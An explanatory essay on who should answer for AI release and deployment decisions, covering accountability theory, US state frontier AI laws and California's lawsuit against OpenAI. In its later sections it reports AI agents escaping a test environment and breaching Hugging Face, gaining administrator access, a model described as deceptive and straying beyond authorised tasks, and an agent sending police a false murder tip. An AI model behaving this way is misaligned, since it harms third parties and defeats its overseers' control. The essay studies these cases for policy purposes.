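# Who should be accountable for AI safety decisions: developers, deployers, buyers, compliance officers, regulators or affected communities

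## The decisions, the parties and the tests for choosing between them

Accountability for AI safety is the question of who must answer for decisions about whether a company releases an AI model, what people may use it for, and how anyone may change it once it is in use. Several organisations usually take part in these decisions. Laws, contracts and local rules have put different ones in charge in different places, and lawyers, philosophers and officials disagree about which should be in charge.

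### One model on its way to a hospital

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that handles text, speech and images. The company tests the model for dangerous behaviour and then sells access to it. Making the model available outside the company, whether to a chosen few or to everyone, is the release decision. A medical software firm buys access, trains the model further on chest X-rays and sells the result to hospitals as a tool that flags possible lung cancer.

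Each sale brings restrictions. The company that trained the model might forbid diagnosis without a doctor, the software firm might sell the tool for adult patients only, and a hospital might require a radiologist to read every scan before looking at the tool's answer. Deployment limits are restrictions like these on who may use a model, for what, or with which safeguards. A model change is an update, further training or an altered safeguard after the system is in use. For example, the software firm might retrain the model for a new type of scanner, or the original company might replace it with a newer version that makes the tool miss tumours it used to catch. Such a change can invalidate the tests the hospital relied on when it bought the tool.

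Brown (2023) describes a similar chain in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The maker of a lung-cancer tool buys a voice recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate comments into the patient's report. Britain's medicines regulator is concerned with the tool's safety, the data protection office with the patients' records, and the Care Quality Commission with the hospital's care. The patient deals only with the hospital.

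Arguments about accountability involve six parties. The developer trains the model; EU law uses the term "provider" for whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market. The software firm in the example is a modifier, a company that changes another company's model and in doing so does a developer's work. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The buyer is the hospital's procurement body, which sets the terms of the contract and can insist on seeing test results before doctors use the tool. Compliance officers work inside the developer or the hospital and check that the organisation follows the rules; this group also includes risk officers and named senior managers. Regulators are public authorities with legal power over companies that make or use AI. The affected community is the patients, who did not choose the tool but are harmed by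 its mistakes.

### What it means to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a particular person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than common usage, since the word has come to cover almost anything good about an institution. Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition also applies to companies and hospitals.

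Those consequences can be a fine, a veto on the decision, the loss of a job or bad publicity. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens requires only that a sanction be possible, not that one follow every time, because without that possibility the actor is only volunteering information.

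Transparency, participation and control do not meet this definition, although people call them accountability. A hospital that publishes its tool's error rate is being transparent, but nobody in particular has to read the figure or act on it. If the hospital consults patients before it buys the tool, they participate in the decision, but the hospital does not have to explain to them what happened when the tool goes wrong. A government can control a company by order or subsidy without ever hearing its reasons. The hospital becomes accountable when it has to report to an inspector who can question its figures and make it stop using the tool.

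Responsibility is broader than accountability. It can mean a duty to prevent harm, a part in causing it, or blame for it afterwards, and a radiologist may be responsible for a missed tumour even if nobody asks her to explain it. Bovens points out that French, German, Spanish and Dutch, among other languages, have no exact equivalent for "accountability" and do not separate it from responsibility. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right, and courts usually decide it after the harm occurs. Liability and accountability can each exist without the other. An insurer may pay the patient's family while nobody explains what happened, and a regulator may question a developer about a release that has hurt no one.

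Most organisations answer to more than one forum. A hospital answers to courts, inspectors, professional bodies, politicians and patients' groups, which want different information and judge the hospital by different standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Thompson (1980), *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, describes the better-known reverse problem, the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The usual answers are to blame the person at the top or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017), *Designing Responsibility*,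 rejects the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one person it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. A developer that releases a risky model because a rival would otherwise release one is making the same excuse. A similar attitude seems to be common in the industry. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who consistently acknowledged harms but thought that dealing with them was someone else's job.

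Machines that keep learning in use raise a further difficulty. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people can justly answer only for what they control. An ordinary machine has an operating manual that describes what it will do, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine does something outside the manual, the manufacturer answers. A machine that keeps learning has no such manual. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator gave a command that caused it. Another example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist to check its answers. Matthias concluded that society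 must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody can justly be blamed.

Philosophers have argued about this ever since. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places their replies between two poles: fatalists think nothing can close the gap, and deflationists think existing institutions can absorb it. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves too many responsible people rather than none. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the parents an explanation, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. With a driverless lorry, the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all owe such an explanation.

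The gap is narrower for decisions about release, limits and changes than for the single acts of a machine that Matthias was writing about. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point. Selling without a warning is a release decision, though, and people make it. In 2023, Matthias told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

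### Control and knowledge

People who want to put one party in charge usually appeal to one or more of six tests: who controls the risk, who knows most about it, who can prevent it at the lowest cost, who is able to pay, who doesn't share in the profit, and who is exposed to the harm.

How much control each party has depends on how the developer supplies the model. Brown describes seven supply arrangements that researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies identified. If customers can only send queries to a model on the developer's own system, the developer can restrict uses by technical means as well as by contract. If the developer sells access to the underlying model and the customer trains it on new data, the developer knows less about the resulting model and has less control over it. But the developer chose that arrangement and can still be held accountable for the choice. A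 party may also have less control in practice than on paper. A radiologist who must check hundreds of scans a day has very little actual control, and blaming her for a miss would make her what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a machine she barely controlled.

Other parties often hold the relevant knowledge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study with funding from Microsoft, traces who knows what along the supply chain. Developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how customers will use them. The firms in the middle, which adapt the model, are often smaller and less skilled. A bank or hospital that uses the model understands its own use best, but it may never hear of a failure that a supplier has already found, most likely because the supplier treats it as a commercial secret. Some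 risks appear only when the parts of a system interact, so no supplier could have reported them. Agents, AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions, add to the problem because the user sets the goal and the agent chooses how to pursue it.

If knowledge were the only test, a firm could escape accountability by not looking for risks. Thompson replies that ignorance does not excuse people who chose it or were negligent. An oil executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular shortcut a drilling team took, if he should have known that crews under pressure to finish fast were likely to take shortcuts. The same standard would hold a developer accountable if it skipped a safety test and then claimed it had not foreseen the harm.

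NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, gives arguments for holding both developers and deployers accountable. Developers make critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge of the model. Deployers choose the setting, and some risks become apparent only there. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged regulators to concentrate on the operators of algorithms because operators make the most important decisions about the algorithms' effect on society. NTIA wanted both developers and deployers to be accountable, with information about intended uses passed down the chain and information about actual effects passed back up. This is sensible, but it does not settle who is accountable when the two disagree about a particular decision.

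### The cost of prevention

Economists start with the cost of precautions. Safeguards at a nuclear power plant are expensive and switching off a hairdryer is not, to use two examples from Harvard's *Law and Economics*. People decide how careful to be by weighing that cost against the accidents they would avoid. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes a legal rule based on this idea. Under the older test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a court itself compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Under the proposed rule, the court instead decides which party is best placed to make that comparison and act on it, and that party bears the loss. Lawyers call this party the "cheapest cost avoider".

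To illustrate the test, suppose a developer sells an X-ray tool to 100 hospitals. The expected harm from the tool's mistakes (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up) is $10m. The developer could fix the tool for $1m and remove 80% of the harm. If each hospital instead spent $50,000 on its own checks, the checks would together remove 60%.

| Who acts | Cost of the fix | Harm prevented | Harm left | Fix plus harm left |
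|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Developer, if its fix removes 80% | $1m | $8m | $2m | $3m |
| 100 hospitals | $5m | $6m | $4m | $9m |
| Developer, if its fix removes only 10% | $1m | $1m | $9m | $10m |

On these figures, the developer should be accountable, because its fix costs 12.5 cents per dollar of harm prevented, compared with about 83 cents for the hospitals' checks. Requiring both precautions would not be justified. Once the developer has acted, only $2m of harm remains, and even if the hospitals' checks removed 60% of that, they would cost $5m to prevent $1.2m of harm.

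Making the hospitals liable instead would raise the total cost from $3m to $9m, because each hospital would face $100,000 of expected harm and would sensibly spend $50,000 to avoid $60,000 of it. The hospitals could do better by paying the developer $10,000 each for its fix, but a hundred of them would have to agree, and each would gain by letting the others pay.

Now suppose that the fault lies in local use. Staff set the scanners differently from one hospital to the next, or ignore the tool's warnings at night, and the developer's fix removes only 10% of the harm. The developer would then spend $1m to prevent $1m of harm. The hospitals' checks still prevent $6m for $5m, so the hospitals should be accountable, though they too would only break even if the checks cost $60,000 each instead of $50,000. Who should be accountable therefore depends on where the fault arises, which may be unknown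 at the time of release. The developer might learn this only from the hospitals' reports, so a duty to report faults can be worth having whoever is liable.

### Money, independence and exposure

The party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost may be unable to pay compensation if it happens. A firm with $2m in assets that faces a possible claim for $50m can lose only the $2m, so it has too little reason to be careful. Brown warns about small companies that sell AI services directly to customers without the power, access or ability to deal with every risk. Ability to pay is a reason to hold large developers, or anyone with good insurance, responsible. It matters more for liability than for accountability, since a poor firm can explain its decisions as well as a rich one. Some disasters would also cost more than any company could pay.

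A company that earns money from a release has a motive to play down the danger. Thompson's remedy is to name overseers in advance who watch how an organisation works and correct its faults, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail to. He wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these aims conflict. Officials who hope for a job in the oil industry will not regulate it with an open mind, yet overseers learn where an organisation's weak points are largely from experience inside it and from colleagues who have become friends. Regulators tend to be more independent, while compliance officers tend to know more about the organisation.

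Patients have the strongest reason to want the X-ray tool to be safe. But they cannot retrain it or switch it off, and making them answer for its mistakes would punish the people it has already hurt. Their exposure is a better reason to let them judge than to make them explain. Control, knowledge, cost and money therefore help to choose what Bovens calls the actor, who explains, while independence and exposure help to choose the forum, which judges. One party can be both. The software firm answers to the hospital under their contract, and the hospital answers to its patients and inspectors.

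### What experts think

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about responsibility for AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's scores and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI with dangerous capabilities. For each risk they knew about, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5, separately for vulnerability to the risk and responsibility for addressing it.

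General-purpose developers received median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. Governance actors, which included governments, regulators and standards bodies, received the same scores for most. Affected people scored 2 to 3 on responsibility for most risks, although they and users were rated the most vulnerable, at 4 to 5 for nearly all. One participant wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Deployers were rated moderately to highly responsible for many risks. The survey had no separate category for procurement bodies or compliance officers.

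Expert opinion like this is useful evidence about what the experts have seen firsthand, such as who can change a model and who is harmed. It also shows that support for putting developers and governments first extends across academia, industry, government and civil society. However, 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

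Saeri and colleagues' scores cannot settle who ought to be accountable. The researchers defined responsibility as obligation, capability and causal influence together, so a score of 5 for developers might mean that they should fix a problem, that they can fix it, or that they cause it. They describe the disagreement over responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not show whether a distant supplier should answer for a harm to which it contributed only indirectly. They also did not ask what each precaution would cost or whether it would work, and the duty moved from the developer to the hospitals in the X-ray example because of those figures. A high score also does not identify the forum to which an actor must answer or the consequences it would face, and the researchers say that their data "cannot clarify how best to hold each actor accountable".

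## State frontier laws: developers write the rules and answer for them

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes AI developers answer for the most serious risks of their most capable models, known as frontier models. Each developer writes a safety framework, which sets out its own rules for testing a model and deciding when it is safe enough to release. The developer must publish the framework and follow it, and the state can ask a court for a penalty if it does not. The developer can release a model without an official's approval.

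Lawmakers settled on this arrangement after stronger proposals failed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which critics faulted for making developers liable for harm. New York's legislature then passed a bill that would have barred some risky releases, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, but the final version contains no such ban. Newsom signed California's new law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The governor of Illinois signed that state's act on 6 July 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, although the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

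### What the developer has to do

All three laws deal only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or an act such as theft or murder without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws would not cover a hospital's X-ray tool that missed tumours in a thousand patients.

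A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It must publish a short report with each release and tell the state about serious incidents, and it must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500m in the previous year. Only large developers need a safety framework, and only they face civil penalties for breaking these rules.

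The framework must cover ten topics, including the level of ability at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach that level, the use of outside testers, and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from theft. The developer must also explain how it reviews its test results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer itself chooses the tests, the danger levels and the safeguards.

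When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk tests, their results and outsiders' role in them. It can publish the summary on the day of release, so outsiders may have no time to object before the release. About every three months, it also sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

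Three state acts contain these rules in almost the same words: California's, copied in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They differ mainly on deadlines, audits and whistleblowers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
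|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500m | Same | Same |
| Must publish | Safety framework; report with each release | Same | Same, plus audit findings |
| Serious incident | Report within 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
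| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, counted from when they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, counted from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so they cannot delay the report by continuing to investigate. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death or injury, but the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public gets only a yearly summary without names.

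New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The acts require developers to disclose their owners, addresses and contacts but, unlike a safety licence, do not require evidence that a model is safe. New York's requirements may become stricter over time because its act creates an office with rulemaking power in the state's Department of Financial Services, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

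California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. If an employee in California sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Neither act protects an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside tester.

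### An audit of the company's own promises

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. New York's bill once had a similar requirement, but legislators removed it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, adds that the final act also omits the bill's whistleblower protections and some of its higher fines.

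The Illinois auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor reports any important departures from the act and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary of the report and a redacted copy. The state can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too.

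The auditor checks whether the company followed the act, including its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that can help make nerve gas unless its filter blocks 99% of requests for that help. Tests show that the filter blocks only 95%, and the developer releases the model anyway. The auditor would report this, and the attorney general could sue. If the developer had promised only to "take the filter's performance into account", the same release would be much harder to punish, although the danger to the public would be the same.

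The laws therefore give developers a reason to write vague promises, though New York's requirement that a framework describe the developer's methods "in detail" may help a little. Developers can also weaken a promise later. A developer that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could in principle loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and explain the change a few weeks afterwards.

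The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to federal securities law, which requires a company selling shares to disclose the risks but does not have the government decide whether the shares are a good investment. Illinois likewise leaves the public and others to judge which models are good or bad. This approach protects the public less well than it protects investors, who can decline to buy shares in a company they distrust. People who distrust a developer can still be victims of a cyberattack by its model.

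In Bovens's terms, the developer is the actor and the state is the forum, and the sanction is a civil penalty that only the attorney general can seek. Injured people cannot sue under the New York or Illinois act, though they can still use other laws. New York also expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. The developer is accountable to the state for keeping its commitments and making truthful statements, but does not have to convince anyone that a release was wise.

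The penalty is also small. For a company that only just qualifies as large, with $500m in revenue, a $1m penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue and a $3m penalty is 0.6%. A court might find several violations in one release, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable product.

### The case for leaving release to the developer

The developer usually knows a new model best, and it may have used the model internally for months before anyone else sees it. It can usually also prevent harm from faults in the model itself at a lower cost than anyone else. An official who had to approve each release would depend on the developer for most of the evidence.

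Detailed rules also become outdated quickly. A test required by statute might remain mandatory long after developers had learned to train models to pass it without making them safer. A developer can replace such a test in its framework as soon as its researchers lose confidence in it. John Bailey makes a related argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

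His colleague Bronwyn Howell puts more of the burden on the companies' leaders. In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) urges them to look to themselves for solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, however, Howell (2026) argues that developers neither can nor should manage every risk alone, and that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters just as much. This fits the laws' narrow scope, which leaves out the local faults that a hospital is better placed to prevent.

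A practical argument also supports the shared model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three acts share one core template. Companies are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, so three states could in effect set rules for the whole country. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports this outcome and calls it "reverse federalism". OpenAI's support makes the laws easier to apply, but it is unsurprising, because the laws let companies write most of their own rules.

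### The case against

A developer that judges its own model has a financial stake in the result, which can bias its judgement even if nobody lies. Test results are often ambiguous, and people with a reason to be optimistic may read them optimistically. In the Brookings Institution piece *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) calls for ways to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest.

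Competition makes this worse. Suppose two developers each have a model ready and could delay its release by six weeks to fix a fault. Waiting saves a company $100m in expected lawsuits and damage to its reputation. A company that waits alone loses $300m of sales to its rival, but if both wait, each loses only $50m.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases now | $0 | Gains $300m |
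| Company waits | Loses $200m | Gains $50m |

Whatever the rival does, the company makes more money by releasing now. The rival faces the same choice, so both release, even though each would be $50m better off if both waited. The figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever customers will switch and waiting alone costs a company more than it saves. A possible penalty of $1m would not change either company's decision.

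A rule that bound both companies could solve the problem, but the state laws do not supply one, because each framework binds only the company that wrote it. The acts do not stop a developer from including an exception for cases in which a competitor has already released a similar model. Thompson's moral objection to "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" would still apply to a developer that relied on such an exception, but the developer would not have broken the law.

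### Two delays and an outside review

Developers do sometimes withhold models over safety concerns. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters also cited a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

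This is good evidence for the argument from knowledge. OpenAI found the problem with its own tests before release and could act without waiting for a regulator to build a case. It is weaker evidence that developers will restrain themselves when they have a lot to lose. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) noted in *AI #195*, so OpenAI went without a new model for only weeks. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a model that a company shelves than about a worrying result that it chooses to ignore.

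SB 53, the only one of the three laws then in force, gave California little power over the decision. The law does not require OpenAI to publish a report on a model it has not released. The state could not have blocked a release under SB 53, and the attorney general could have sought a penalty only if OpenAI had broken its own framework, misled the public or failed to file a document.

Two months later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller research projects would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. None of the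 state laws would have required Anthropic to delay training or to justify starting on time.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by 2 to 3 days. That is about 5% to 7% of the time that Anthropic gave up. A plausible reason is that research continues at Anthropic and its rivals during the pause.

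The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, and different assumptions would give a different number. It also does not cover every purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its next model from theft, that model will be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive elsewhere on almost the same day. But the estimate supports the argument about competition. One careful company can make its own products safer but can do much less about the pace of the industry.

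The third case tests whether developers know their own models well enough. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

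That verdict is a problem for anyone who relies on the developer's superior knowledge. Anthropic knew more about its models than METR did, but neither had the evidence to rule out the danger. The reassurance would also weaken as models became more capable. Unless the safeguards improved, a developer could use the same methods next year, reach the same conclusion and be wrong.

METR's review also went further than an Illinois audit must. An Illinois auditor has to report whether the developer complied with the act, whereas METR asked whether the developer's conclusion was correct. Some of the material that Anthropic had withheld from the public lowered METR's opinion of the company's safeguards, so redacted documents can give outsiders too favourable a picture. But METR cannot stop a release or impose a fine, and it can do little beyond publishing its judgement.

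### Who falls below the threshold

All of these duties depend on a compute threshold that may be out of date. Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote there that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities, although computing power remains very important.

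A fixed computation threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same level of ability. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train in the first year would take 10^26 in the second and about 3.3 × 10^25 in the third. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not apply to the model trained in the second year or the third, even though each would be just as dangerous as the first.

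All three states add the computation used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. This stops a developer from dividing one large run into several small ones. The rule does not obviously cover a company that builds on someone else's work.

| What happens | Total for the model | Probable result |
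|---|---|---|
| A developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations, then adds 2 × 10^25 of further training | 1.1 × 10^26 | Covered |
| The developer stops after the original run | 9 × 10^25 | Not covered |
| A second company adds 2 × 10^25 to the first developer's model | 1.1 × 10^26 | The model is over the threshold, but the second company is probably not a frontier developer |
| A developer spends 3 × 10^25 training a small model on the answers of a large one | 3 × 10^25, if the large model's training does not count | Probably not covered |

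The second company in the table probably falls outside these laws. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computation that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the company's own share is only 2 × 10^25. The Illinois definition is shorter and leaves slightly more room to argue that the company is covered. None of the definitions mentions the computation that went into the larger model from which the small model learned.

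The laws don't apply to a company that has never begun training a model above the threshold, however capable its models are. They probably do apply to Anthropic, since "most" suggests that at least one of its models exceeded the threshold. Its smaller models are still largely exempt, so it does not have to include them in its framework or publish a risk report when it releases them. California and Illinois encourage developers to report serious incidents with such models but do not require it. California's whistleblower section does cover catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's general-purpose models of any size, while the corresponding section in Illinois covers only frontier models.

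The revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up could raise $5bn from investors, train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and have almost no sales. It would have to publish the basic release report and disclose incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or face civil penalties under the acts.

Outsiders also cannot easily check which developers are above the 10^26 threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. If well-informed observers misjudge these figures, a state official may have little reason to question a developer that claims to be below the threshold.

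California has at least planned for the number to become outdated. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, although it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider, including whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether others can verify this.

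States could lower the compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American number, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That threshold would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the revenue test would still exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties. But a lower threshold would also become outdated. A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but a developer would learn whether the law applied only after training and testing the model, and it would probably run those tests itself.

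## California against OpenAI: the developer sued after an incident

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents carried out during a test. OpenAI did not need outside approval to run the test. California can already seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own safety framework. The lawsuit goes further by asking a judge to decide whether OpenAI tested its models safely enough and, if it did not, to order changes.

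### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other developers share. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models were taking an internal test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had relaxed its usual restrictions. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets (Virtualization Review, 2026).

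The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents running on experimental models. It also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and in the preceding weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. By its own account, OpenAI realised that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

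OpenAI has conceded part of this. In its August technical report, the company said that in late May it saw models escaping from their test environment and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) likewise reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs. These admissions help the state more than anything else now public because they show that OpenAI could have stopped the test more than a month before the attack.

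The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It mentions attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health records. In another incident, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each incident was. The state says OpenAI refused to provide those details and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

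OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. It says it has published the technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

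Other labs have the problem too. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and tried to fill in visa applications (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*). That does not excuse OpenAI, but a court order that binds only OpenAI would leave its rivals free to test as before and give OpenAI a reason to resist any safeguard that slows it down.

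### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The first claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which despite its name also protects consumers. It prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state must prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. Courts test unfairness in several ways, commonly by weighing the harm a practice does against the company's reasons for it. To prove fraud, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. A private person suing under this law must have lost money or property, but the attorney general does not need to find anyone who did.

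The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it had evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. OpenAI might answer that general statements about safety are too vague to deceive anyone. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception, so the claim, like the state laws on safety frameworks, gives developers a reason to be vague.

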